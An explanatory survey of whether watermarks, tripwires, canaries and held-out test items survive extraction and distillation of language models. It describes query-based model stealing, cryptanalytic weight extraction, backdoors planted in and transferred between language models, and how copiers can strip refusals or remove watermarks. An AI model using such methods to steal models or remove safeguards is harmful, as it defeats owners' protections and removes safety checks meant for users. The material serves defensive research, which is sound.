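# Can hidden safety mechanisms survive model extraction and distillation?

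## What are hidden safety mechanisms, and what would it mean for them to survive?

Hidden safety mechanisms are things people plant in or around an AI model so that they can later learn, for example, whether a rival has copied the model or whether its training data included the answers to a test. The four kinds that matter here are backdoor watermarks and related tripwires, which are in the model's behaviour; text watermarks, which are in its choice of words; canaries, which are in documents that may become training data; and held-out items, which test writers keep private. Most of these depend on a secret, and anyone who pays can question a commercial language model. A customer who sends enough questions may discover the secret. The customer may also train a second model on the answers, and the secret may or may not carry over to that copy.

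The question became pressing in 2026. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI described copying on an industrial scale in a joint cybersecurity advisory on Chinese AI developers (2026). Between the two, Anthropic announced that future Claude models would write watermarked text (*How Claude's text watermark works*, 2026).

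### The four mechanisms

A backdoor, in machine learning, is trained-in misbehaviour that only particular inputs set off. Backdoors are normally a danger, but in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) used them to prove ownership of classifiers, the models that sort inputs such as photographs under labels. The owner picks a set of inputs $T$, the triggers, and assigns each a deliberately wrong label, $T_L(x) \neq f(x)$, where $f(x)$ is the label a person would give. The owner then trains a model that labels ordinary inputs correctly but reliably gives the triggers their assigned wrong labels. An independently trained model is unlikely to make the same mistakes, so an owner who suspects that a service is running a copy of the model can send it the triggers and count how many of the assigned labels it returns.

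In a language model, the planted response is a piece of text. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) defines the mark, which much of the literature calls a fingerprint, as a trigger prompt paired with a target completion. The check succeeds if the suspect model's output begins with the target. Owners usually plant several pairs. Chain & Hash, one of the schemes tested in *The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026), uses a cryptographic hash to assign ten private questions responses from a bank of 256, and two distinct matches count as proof. A model that picked responses at random from the bank would get two matches less than once in a thousand tries.

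A tripwire uses the same trick to detect copying. Map-makers used to print fake streets and then look for them on their rivals' maps. Similarly, a model provider can feed an invented fact to accounts it suspects of copying its model, then check whether a competitor's model repeats it.

A text watermark marks everything the model writes. The provider adds it during generation so that someone with the secret key can later estimate whether the model helped write a passage. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at many points several tokens would fit. Anthropic's example is a sentence about cold weather that can continue with "overcast" or "grey". Normally a random number determines which one the model writes. With a watermark, a number computed from the key and the preceding few words determines it instead, and the text looks the same to a reader.

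Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, give the arithmetic for one well-studied version, the Gumbel-max scheme. For every candidate token $v$, the key and the context yield a number $R_v$ between 0 and 1. The model writes the token with the largest value of

$$R_v^{1/p_v}$$

where $p_v$ is the token's ordinary probability. Say "overcast" has probability 0.6 and number 0.5, while "grey" has probability 0.4 and number 0.8. The two values come to about 0.32 and 0.57, so the model writes "grey". Averaged over possible keys, each word still appears at its ordinary rate. The detector recomputes the numbers and adds up $-\ln(1-R)$ for the tokens in the passage. Text written without the key averages 1 per token; "grey" here contributes 1.61. Over a long passage such small excesses make a total that chance would hardly produce. Where only one token is right the key has nothing to decide,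 which is why code and strictly factual prose carry less of the mark, and short passages of any kind are hard to judge.

A canary is a unique string that someone places in a document or dataset. The name comes from the canary in a coal mine and goes back to *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018). To measure how much private data a model memorises and might expose, they inserted the sentence "The random number is 281265017" into a small collection of financial news and trained a model on it. The model gave that sentence a probability roughly fifteen times higher than the next most likely version with other digits.

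Test designers then borrowed the idea. Each task in BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests for language models, contains an identifying string. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) explains that a model that can recite the string has probably seen the collection in training. Developers can also search for the string and remove pages that contain it before training. This filtering requires the string to be public, so the string is hidden only in the sense that ordinary readers never see it.

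Held-out items are test questions that their authors never publish. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare a model that has already seen the test questions to a student who saw the exam paper beforehand, whose perfect score means nothing. Public questions do leak. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, when given problem 66 from HumanEval, a public set of programming exercises, solved it and then wrote out problems 67 to 70 in order. Evaluators, including government institutes and independent testing organisations, therefore withhold some questions, especially from the companies whose models they test.

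*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that an evaluator who tests a commercial model through its API, the channel customers' software uses to send it questions, reveals the test questions to the model's owner in plain text. If the weights are available for download, the evaluator can avoid this by running the test on private machines.

### Teachers, students and levels of access

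To copy a model by query, someone sends questions $q_1, \ldots, q_B$ to the original model, called the teacher, records its responses $r_1, \ldots, r_B$, and trains a second model, called the student, to respond in the same way. This training step is distillation. It is not improper in itself, and developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Model extraction is the broader term for any recovery of a model's parameters or behaviour by sending it queries and recording the answers.

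Academic experiments on extraction are much smaller than the real campaigns. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000 questions in most of its comparisons and at most 10,000, while Anthropic reported millions of exchanges.

Attackers differ in what they receive from each query, and much of the disagreement over whether a secret is safe depends on this difference. The weakest attacker sees only the final text. Liu and colleagues build their benchmark around this case. Their attacker lacks the model's parameters, the private training data, the token probabilities and, where the provider has planted a mark, the secret key and the detector's threshold. The attacker also never receives the unmarked version of a marked response, so cannot compare the two.

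An attacker who sees only a model's final text learns little from a wrong guess, but one who can read token probabilities can tell a close guess from a hopeless one and rank the candidates. Carlini and colleagues assume an attacker who can read these probabilities. For their canary, the most probable sentences after the true one were near misses, most of them differing from it by a digit or two.

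Providers often withhold a model's reasoning traces, the working it writes before its final answer, while still selling the answers. In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that operators had tried to extract this protected reasoning by manipulating interactions with its models, without breaking its encryption or entering a database. Traces are valuable for training a student model because they show how the original model reached its answer. A watermark that covers only the final answer does not mark the trace.

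An attacker who has the full weights, either by stealing them or because the developer published them, does not need to distil the model. *Construction-Driven Injection* describes how such an attacker can try to erase a planted mark by fine-tuning the model (training it further on new data), quantizing it (storing its numbers at lower precision) or pruning it (deleting some of its connections). The attacker can also add a filter that blocks odd-looking inputs. The attacker then runs the model as a service, and the rightful owner is now the one who can only send queries and examine the text that comes back.

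### Three senses of survival

A mechanism can survive in three senses. Secrecy means that queries do not reveal it. Inheritance means that it appears in a model trained on the original's outputs. Removal resistance means that it stays detectable after someone has tried to strip it from the copy. People who say that a watermark "survives" distillation may mean any of these, and success in one sense is only weak evidence of success in the others.

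Suppose a developer trains a model to answer the phrase "marble otter Tuesday" with "The ferry leaves at noon." A customer can send a million questions about tax law and programming without ever typing it, so the phrase stays secret. But if the customer trains a student model on the million answers, the student will treat the phrase as nonsense, because a phrase rare enough to stay secret is also missing from the training data, along with its response.

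Now suppose the model ends every answer with the sentence about the ferry. A student model would learn the habit almost at once, but anyone reading the answers would notice it just as quickly and could delete the sentence with a search-and-replace before training began.

Sun and colleagues planted marks of this sort in small open models using five earlier schemes, including Chain & Hash and Instructional Fingerprinting. Each scheme verified correctly on the marked original under default settings. They then distilled students from marked versions of one model, Qwen2.5-3B, using 1,000 answers each time and varying the share of mathematics questions from none to 80%. All five schemes failed in every student.

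Their own scheme, PROSE, spreads its signal through ordinary answers on a chosen subject, using the way the concluding sentence relates a calculation to its result. When mathematics made up only 5% of the training mix, the student showed the pattern in 57 of 100 test answers, above the threshold of 22 for claiming ownership. With no mathematics in the mix, PROSE failed too, so its survival depends heavily on what the copier asks about. Spreading a signal out also seems not to be enough by itself, since one of the five schemes that failed, a word-choice watermark covering mathematical answers in general, left no detectable trace even when mathematics made up 80% of the mix. A thousand answers may be too little text for a statistical mark of that kind, and a larger training set for the student could give a different result.

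The same schemes rank differently on resistance to removal, meaning how much tampering a mark can take in a direct copy of the weights. Chain & Hash still verified in all three test models after pruning at the 50% setting, and Instructional Fingerprinting did not. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general dataset of instructions and answers, erased both marks from the one model on which Sun and colleagues tried it. A scheme that is not inherited at all can thus be fairly robust in stolen weights, though further training on some datasets can still erase it.

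Adi and colleagues formally defined resistance to removal, which they called unremovability. The attacker receives the marked model and a public verification key, but not the secret key used to make the mark. The attacker wins by producing a model of about the same accuracy that fails the owner's check. A scheme is unremovable if every attacker with realistic computing time has only a negligible chance of winning.

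A definition like this has to make an exception for an attacker who trains a new model from scratch, since no mark in the old model could affect the new one. Adi and colleagues do this by asking whether having the marked model made the attacker's job any easier. They also assume that the attacker can easily look up the correct label for any input. Under that assumption, distillation gains the attacker nothing, because the teacher's answers are no better than the labels already available. A backdoor can therefore meet the definition even if it is absent from every distilled copy. The assumption is reasonable for classifying photographs but fits language models badly, because people query the teacher to get good answers to hard questions, which are difficult to get otherwise.

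### When success means finding nothing

Watermark owners want their mark to appear in the copy. Test authors usually want the opposite for canaries and held-out items. They hope that developers will filter out pages containing the canary and that the private questions will never reach a training set, so a model that inherits either one is a sign of failure. *Reasons to care about canary strings* reports that two leading models, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, can reproduce the BIG-bench string. The string worked as a detector in that case, but developers either had not filtered out the pages containing it or had missed some copies.

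Even that does not show that the models trained on the test questions. The string also appears in blog posts about AI evaluation, and Google has confirmed that it filters its training data by searching for the questions themselves rather than the canary.

A model's failure to produce the string is harder to interpret, because the developer may have removed the whole test or removed only the string and kept the questions. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) notes that the method fails against anyone who wants the leaked questions to raise a score.

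## What does a copy made from a model's answers contain?

What a copy contains depends on how it was made. Some attacks calculate a model's weights from its answers, and a complete set of weights includes every hidden trigger. Others recover a single layer of a large model. The commercial campaigns train a student on recorded answers, and the student mostly learns what those answers show. The main exception is a student that starts from the same weights as its teacher, which can also learn things the answers don't show.

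### Calculating the weights

The oldest attacks treat a model as a set of equations to solve. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, attacked the prediction services that companies such as Amazon and BigML were then selling. Their simplest target was logistic regression, a classifier that multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds the results to a constant, and turns the sum into a probability:

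$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot x + \beta)}}$$

The services returned this probability along with the label, so a customer could undo the last step:

$$\ln\frac{f(x)}{1-f(x)} = w \cdot x + \beta$$

Every answer then gives one linear equation in the unknown weights. A model with $d$ features has $d+1$ unknowns, so $d+1$ independent queries are enough to solve for them.

Three questions are enough to fully recover a toy spam filter with two features, the number of exclamation marks in a message and whether the sender is in the address book. For a message with no exclamation marks from an unknown sender, the filter returns 0.622. The formula converts this to 0.5, which must be the constant $\beta$. Adding one exclamation mark raises the output to 0.924, or 2.5 after conversion, so the first weight is 2. A message from a known sender without exclamation marks returns 0.378, or −0.5 after conversion,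 so the second weight is −1.

Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average, and at most 113, to copy a logistic regression trained on a public dataset. This would have cost less than ten cents on Google's platform. Copying a small neural network with 2,225 parameters took 11,125 queries, and the copy agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs. When the models returned only labels, without probabilities, the attacks still worked but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

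Deeper neural networks need a different method. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) describes an attack on networks whose neurons output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. When the attacker varies the input along a straight line, the network's output follows straight segments joined at bends. Each bend is where one neuron switches on or off, and the attacker works out that neuron's weights from the change in slope. The attacker recovers the first layer this way, subtracts its effect, and moves on to the next. Extracting a digit recogniser with about 100,000 parameters took about 3 million queries and less than an hour. The copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000003.

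To carry out the attack, the attacker has to know the network's architecture, feed it arbitrary numbers as input and read its output at full 64-bit precision. Such attacks have improved steadily since then but are still far from working on commercial language models. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023), Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues attacked an image classifier with 1.2 million parameters. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) identified limitations that had kept such attacks from recovering weights beyond the third hidden layer, and proposed fixes.

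In December 2026, *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (Zheng, Chen and Dong, 2026) extended the method to a complete Transformer block, the unit that language models repeat dozens of times. The researchers recovered a block with just over a million parameters, using roughly one query for every two to four parameters. Even when the block ran at the lowest precision they tried, the copy's output was off by less than 1%. But they tested a synthetic block on its own, and the attacker could submit any vectors of numbers and read the block's full numerical output. A customer of a commercial service sends words through many such blocks and gets words back.

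An exact copy contains every trigger, whether or not the attacker has any idea that triggers exist, because the planted responses are a consequence of the weights. "Exact" has to be taken strictly, though. The 2020 paper calls a copy $g$ of a model $f$ $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-functionally equivalent if

$$\Pr_{x}\left[\,|f(x)-g(x)| \le \varepsilon\,\right] \ge 1-\delta$$

There are no exceptions when $\delta = 0$, but when $\delta = 10^{-9}$, one input in a billion may get a completely different answer, and a good trigger occurs less often than that.

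Extraction attacks with less access to a model can miss more of it. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) describes an attack that recovers small networks from their labels alone. The copies agree with the originals on over 98% of 100,000 random inputs. The attack recovers all neurons except dead and almost-dead ones, which ordinary inputs never or rarely activate. A neuron that responded only to a secret trigger would look the same as these, so a copy could match the original on nearly all random inputs and still lack the backdoor.

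### Recovering one layer

In 2024 an attack of this mathematical kind succeeded against commercial language models for the first time, although it recovered only the final layer. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, exploited a mismatch in size. Before choosing each token, a language model summarises the text so far in a list of $h$ numbers, the hidden state. The final layer, a matrix $W$, turns these into a score for each of the $l$ tokens in the vocabulary:

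$$z = W\,g(p)$$

Here $g(p)$ is the hidden state for prompt $p$ and $z$ is the list of scores. The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, while the hidden state has only a few thousand numbers.

Imagine a model with a vocabulary of four words and a hidden state of just two numbers, $a$ and $b$. Its scores for any prompt might be

$$a \cdot (1, 0, 2, 1) + b \cdot (0, 1, 1, -1)$$

If a model computes its scores from two hidden numbers, every response after the first two different ones is a mixture of those two. Someone who sees only the scores can therefore infer how many hidden numbers there are by counting the responses that aren't mixtures of others. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model, that count stopped rising at 2,048, the model's true hidden dimension.

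The same calculation yields the final layer, up to one ambiguity. Rotating or stretching the hidden state and undoing the change in $W$ leaves every score the same, so the two versions cannot be distinguished from any set of scores.

Services did not return full lists of scores, but some showed the probabilities of the top few tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Customers could combine the two features to work out the remaining scores. With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues extracted the final layers of its ada and babbage models for under $20 in total and found hidden dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048. They also recovered the hidden dimension of one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo for about $200, and estimated that extracting its whole final layer would cost about $2,000. They told the affected providers before publishing, and OpenAI and Google then changed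 their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The paper suggests, among other mitigations, refusing requests that use both features at once, since the attack is about ten times cheaper when they are combined.

An attacker who has this layer learns the model's width but almost nothing about its triggers, because $W$ converts the final hidden state into words in the same way for every prompt. If a model responds to the trigger "marble otter Tuesday" with a sentence about a ferry, it has detected the phrase in earlier layers.

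Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their extraction past the final layer. Khilar (2026) gives a reason in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*. In one matrix just below the final layer of a toy model, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights acted only on directions that the inputs never took. These weights had no effect on any output, so no number of queries could recover them. A trigger poses a milder version of this problem, because ordinary queries don't activate the weights behind it but a query containing the trigger can.

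### Imitating the answers

The third route aims to copy the model's behavior rather than its weights. According to *Let Them Steal* (2026), Orekondy and colleagues' *Knockoff Nets* (2019) and other papers extended extraction to deep image models by training a substitute on a prediction service's outputs. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) lists later attacks on language models, which sent random words, Wikipedia passages and reading-comprehension questions to a language service and trained on the responses. The modern version of this approach is the distillation of large language models.

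The two forms of distillation transfer different amounts of information from teacher to student. In sequence distillation, the student trains on the text the teacher wrote. In logit distillation, it also trains on the probability the teacher gave to every other possible token at each step. A developer distilling an in-house model can use either form, but an outsider who buys text can use only sequence distillation.

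Whether a backdoor survives distillation depends heavily on whether the student learns from the teacher's text or its probabilities. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teachers from the Qwen and Gemma families to refuse any request that contained a trigger. The teachers refused at least 99% of these requests. The researchers then distilled students on material without backdoor examples. Students trained on the teachers' text refused 0% to 3% of triggered requests, about the same as models not distilled from the teachers. Students trained on the teachers' probabilities for answers to ordinary instructions refused 19% to 85.5%.

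A plausible explanation is that the probabilities show what the teacher nearly wrote. Mansurov and colleagues got their highest rates with a trigger built from common words such as "name" and "many". One of those words alone may make a refusal slightly more likely without making the teacher refuse. That change would appear in the probabilities even if the written answer looked normal.

### How often a copier meets a trigger

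An outsider's student can learn a rare backdoor from examples only if the copier happens to send the trigger. Suppose that the trigger occurs in a fraction $p$ of queries and that the copier sends $N$ of them. The expected number of encounters is $Np$, and if the queries are independent, the chance of having none is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-Np}$$

The campaigns that Anthropic described in February 2026 involved about 16 million exchanges, so let $N$ be 16 million. Suppose the owner draws a trigger of three random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are $10^{15}$ such sequences, so the chance that the right one starts at any given position in a query is $10^{-15}$. Because the trigger is random, this holds whatever the copier writes about. If each query is 1,000 tokens long, the chance $p$ that a query contains the trigger is about $10^{-12}$. The expected number of encounters across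 all the queries is then 0.000016, and the chance of even one is about 1 in 60,000. A fourth random token would make that chance 100,000 times smaller.

| Share of queries with the trigger | Expected encounters in 16 million queries | Chance of no encounter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion (three random tokens) | 0.000016 | 99.998% |
| 1 in 16 million | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 5.3 million | 3 | 5% |
| 1 in 64,000 | 250 | practically zero |

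The last row uses a figure from research on data poisoning. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model. According to *Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), the finding shows that success depends more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data. A trigger would have to occur in about 1.6 of every 100,000 queries to appear 250 times in 16 million.

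At that rate, the trigger is far too common to stay secret. If the same service answered 10 million ordinary queries a day and the trigger were as common in those, about 156 of them would get the planted response, and someone would soon complain.

The number 250 is only a rough guide to distillation, because Souly and colleagues studied pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of general text. Someone who poisons that text can put both the trigger and the response in every poisoned document. In distillation, the copier writes the questions and doesn't want to include the trigger. The student also usually starts from a pretrained model and trains on far fewer examples, often repeating them several times. Each example that contains the trigger may therefore affect the student more than it would in pretraining.

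Sumit and colleagues trained teacher models to refuse any request containing the string "tq", then distilled smaller students on 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the string. When "tq" came at the end of the prompt, students from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families refused triggered requests at least 95% of the time. When it came at a random position, the rate was 79% for Gemma, 47% for Llama and 16% for Qwen. Whether 150 examples were enough therefore depended on the student and on the trigger's position.

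These students trained on the teachers' probabilities as well as their text. For the Qwen student with the string at the end, training on text alone lowered the rate from 95% to 62%. Other students learned the backdoor from the examples and hardly needed the teacher. Llama and Gemma students that trained on human-written answers, with the fixed refusal attached to the same 150 prompts, still refused on "tq" 87% to 93% of the time.

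A student trained this way learns its own version of the trigger. The Gemma teachers reacted to "tq" anywhere in the prompt, but students that had seen it only at the end reacted to it only in that position. The Qwen students refused 95% of prompts containing "tq" and 44% of prompts containing other meaningless two-letter strings.

None of this shows how a student would fare with 250 triggered examples among 16 million. In these experiments, 5% of the prompts carried the trigger, about 3,000 times the share in the last row of the table. If the absolute number of triggered examples is what matters in distillation too, this difference in share hardly matters, but Sumit and colleagues didn't test any share between zero and 2%.

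### Suppressed abilities stay behind

Research on unlearning also tests this rule. Unlearning means training a model to lose a particular ability, such as knowledge useful for building weapons. Current methods mostly hide the ability, and a little further training on the subject brings it back. Like an unused trigger, a suppressed ability is present in the weights but absent from the answers.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether such an ability passes from a model to its student. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, then used three standard methods to suppress the Korean. In a second experiment, they trained a model on all four arithmetic operations and then tried to remove multiplication and division. They distilled each suppressed model into a student with random starting weights,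 then tried to restore the ability with further training at several learning rates, counting only the most successful attempt.

The suppressed models recovered their Korean and multiplication quickly. Students trained on their answers recovered these abilities much more slowly, in some cases about as slowly as a model that had never seen the material. The weakest result came from a suppression method that had worked poorly in the teacher, which still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems, compared with 1.3% for the best method. A student can learn some of the suppressed ability if the teacher's answers still show it.

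In a further comparison, Lee and colleagues trained two students to match the outputs of a model that had never seen the unwanted material. One student started from random weights, and the other started as a model that already had the unwanted ability. Both ended up answering almost exactly like the teacher, but when they were then trained on the unwanted material, the second student regained the ability far faster than the first learned it, because of the weights it had started with. Distillation passes on a model's answers, and two models can give the same answers while holding different things in their weights.

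This strongly supports the rule, because these students matched the teacher's full probabilities, which contain more information than any customer gets. But the result is limited because the students started from random weights. A company that distils a rival's model will probably start from a capable model of its own, which already has its own abilities.

### Traits can pass through unrelated data

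A second result from 2025 appears to break the rule. In the experiments from Cloud and colleagues' *Subliminal Learning* (2025), as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a teacher model is given an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats" and then continues lists of numbers. The lists never mention cats, but a student model trained on them sometimes shows the same obsession, even opening a reply with "Purrfect!"

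The effect is strongest when teacher and student start as the same model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students on a million number sequences written by a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The student that started as the same Qwen model named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. A Llama student named it in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000 before training.

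Cloud and colleagues explained this with a theorem about shared starting weights, and a simplified version shows the idea. Let teacher and student both start from weights $\theta_0$, and let the teacher's love of cats be a small change $\Delta$ to those weights. On any input $x$, the outputs of the two models then differ by about $J_x\Delta$, where the matrix $J_x$ records how much each output changes when each weight changes. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by $\eta J_x^\top J_x \Delta$, where $\eta$ is the size of the step. To see whether this movement points the same way as $\Delta$, take the product of the two:

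$$\Delta^\top\left(\eta J_x^\top J_x \Delta\right) = \eta\,\|J_x\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

The result is never negative, whatever $x$ is about. Learning to continue lists of numbers like the teacher therefore moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, and part of the difference in weights that it reduces is what makes the teacher fond of cats. A student with different starting weights has a different $J_x$, so its steps are not guaranteed to point towards the teacher.

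Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how closely the student's starting point has to match the teacher's. They trained many students in each condition and looked at those that were more likely to name the chosen animal than every control student was. Among small Pythia models, 97% of students met this criterion when teacher and student were the same model, and the median increase in the probability of naming the animal was 35 percentage points. With the same initial weights but pretraining data in a different order, the median increase was 6 points. With different weights and a different order, 19% of students met the criterion, and the median increase was 0.8 points.

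Transfer can happen without identical starting weights, but it is then usually weak. In a second model family, OLMo, sharing the initial weights helped no more than sharing the pretraining data, which the simple theory does not predict. Tang and colleagues also found transfer when they trained all of a Pythia model's weights. This is evidence against LoRA, a common shortcut that trains only a small add-on to the model, being the cause.

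The numbers in the teacher's answers carried a sign of the trait that no reader would notice and that mainly models closely related to the teacher could pick up. When Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers with random draws that kept only how often the teacher began a list with each number, the Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, and the OLMo students acquired 5% to 36%. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) locates the trait in a direction within the model's internal activity, and part of that direction is specific to each model.

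Unlike a fondness for cats, which affects everything a model writes, a backdoor has no effect until its trigger appears. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed that even a backdoor can pass through lists of numbers. The teacher model answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Three students with the same base model trained on 90,000 of the teacher's number sequences, with access to its probabilities. They answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names (15.0% to 38.8% across the three students) and on none with men's names.

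With text alone, the effect needed 50 times as many sequences, 4.5 million in all. French first appeared after about 3.4 million training examples. Its rate peaked at 17.0%, then fell to 8.5% by the end of training.

This is hard to reconcile with the near-zero rates that Mansurov and colleagues got from text, since some of their students also shared a base model with the teacher. The volume of data may explain part of the difference. The kind of trigger may explain more, because the base model has already learned "a woman's name" as a category but has learned no meaning for 86465, one of the strings they tried. Nobody has yet shown that a random-string trigger can pass to a student through ordinary text that never contains the string.

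A rival laboratory that uses its own base model seems likely to copy little through subliminal learning. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters, then trained two students on its answers to unrelated questions. The student that shared the teacher's base model improved from 27.3% to as much as 59.8% at letter counting. The student built on Nemotron scored 9.5%, no better than before, even though direct training on letter counting raised its score to 80.9%. Broad preferences may transfer more widely. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which filtered natural-language text passed them between model families.

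Knowledge of test questions could also pass from teacher to student this way, which would matter to anyone who relies on held-out questions. Mansurov and colleagues trained teachers on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and found that students trained only on the teachers' number sequences gained an average of 3.2 points on questions from the same test. But the evidence is thin. They ran a control for only one student, which gained 3.5 points with the teacher trained on GPQA and 2.0 points with a teacher that had never seen it.

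The contrast was clearer on ARC-Challenge, another set of science questions, where the student gained 6.3 points with the trained teacher and lost 2.6 with the untrained one. But the trained teacher had studied only the separate training questions, so its students may have become better at the task without learning any leaked answers.

### Why safeguards can get lost

The same reasoning applies to developers' best-known safeguards, which are not secret. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a copier who asks about programming and mathematics makes few such requests and so sees few refusals. Refusals are still much more common than secret triggers. If one exchange in a thousand contained a refusal, a set of 16 million exchanges would include 16,000, probably enough to teach the student model to refuse. But a copier who wants a capable student has good reason to delete the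 refusals before training, and they are easy to find.

Providers also run classifiers, separate programs that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Because classifiers are not part of the model, training a copy on the model's answers will not reproduce them. They still affect the copy indirectly, because whoever is making it never receives the blocked answers.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) says the company's safeguards "do not transfer" when an unauthorised laboratory distils its models. It adds that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the exchanges collected from the original model contain little about those subjects. Anthropic attributes this to general reasoning ability, which improves performance on nearly every task.

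The mechanism is plausible, but "do not transfer" is too strong as a general rule. *Let Them Steal* cites work by Liang and colleagues (2024) on an extraction method that preserves the original model's safety properties as well as its abilities. A copier who keeps the refusals in the training data can evidently pass some of them on, so whether safeguards survive depends largely on the copier's choices.

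Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, and it presents the finding about dangerous tasks without test scores. Outsiders' safety tests of finished products could not settle the matter alone, because a model that gives dangerous answers may have lost its refusals through distillation, or its developer may never have trained it to refuse. To distinguish these cases, someone would have to train one base model with and without the harvested answers, then test both versions for refusals and dangerous skills.

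Anthropic's claim that dangerous abilities spread is consistent with the unlearning experiments, in which unwanted abilities failed to reach the student, because the students had different starting points. Lee and colleagues used students with random weights, which could learn Korean only from their teacher's outputs. A rival's student has already been trained on years of scientific literature and public code, and may need only better reasoning from the teacher to put that knowledge to dangerous use.

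## Do backdoor watermarks and tripwires carry over to a copied model?

Ordinary backdoor watermarks usually disappear when someone trains a copy on a model's answers. Since 2020, researchers have designed watermarks that carry over much better, but others have found ways to remove many of them from the copy. Most of this work is on small classifiers that return a probability for every label. Language models that return only text are harder to watermark in this way.

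### How an owner plants and checks a trigger set

Adi and colleagues marked image classifiers with 100 abstract pictures, giving each one a random label such as "automobile". During training they added two of these pictures to every batch of ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the marked model gave all 100 pictures their assigned labels, while an unmarked model matched seven by chance. Accuracy on ordinary photographs was similar, at 93.8% with the mark and 93.4% without.

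To use the pictures as evidence, the owner must show that they existed before the dispute. Otherwise anyone could feed odd pictures to someone else's model, write down the answers and call them a watermark. Adi and colleagues solve this with cryptographic commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. The owner publishes a commitment to each picture and label in advance, in a place that records the date. In a dispute, the owner reveals the pictures and labels to a judge, who checks that they match the commitments and that the suspect model returns nearly all the assigned labels.

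This check reveals the secret pictures, and anyone who has seen them can retrain the model to label them differently. Adi and colleagues therefore also outline a protocol that proves ownership without revealing the pictures.

They then tried to erase the mark by training the marked model further, with as much data and time as the original training. Marks planted from the start of training mostly survived. Marks added to a finished model were weaker, and one kind of retraining removed much of the mark from a 100-class classifier. But all these tests started from the marked weights, whereas someone who copies a model by querying it starts from other weights and can learn only from the model's answers.

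### Why the mark gets lost in copying

Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, show the problem with a model small enough to work through by hand. It takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and should answer 1 if their sum is greater than 1, and 0 otherwise. The owner adds a mark: whenever $x_2 = -1$, which no ordinary input contains, the model should answer 1 regardless of $x_1$. This network does both jobs:

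$$\hat{y} = \sigma\big(R(x_1) + 2R(x_2) - R(x_2+2) + 1\big)$$

Here $R$ replaces negative numbers with zero, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability that is above one half when the total is positive. For ordinary inputs the total simplifies to $x_1 + x_2 - 1$, which is correct for the task. At $x_2 = -1$ the total is $x_1$, so the model answers 1 as planned.

A copier who sends only ordinary inputs and trains on the answers ends up with

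$$\hat{y} = \sigma\big(0.96\,R(x_1) + 1.08\,R(x_2) - 1\big)$$

This is nearly the same on the task. But at $x_2 = -1$ the total is at most −0.04, so the copy answers 0 and the mark is lost. The term that carried the mark, $R(x_2+2)$, was also active on ordinary inputs, so a mark can fail to transfer even when it shares a neuron with the task.

Larger networks tend to separate the main task from the watermark further. Jia and colleagues trained a network with 32 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits and watermarked it using images with a small white square in the corner. Digits with the square activated fewer neurons than ordinary digits did, and mostly different ones. Ordinary queries therefore reveal little about the part of the network that recognises the square.

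*On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) presented removal attacks, inspired by model stealing, that exploited this weakness. In *Class-feature Watermark* (2025), Xiao, Ye and colleagues credit a 2022 survey by Lukas and colleagues with showing that extraction could remove the watermarks of that period.

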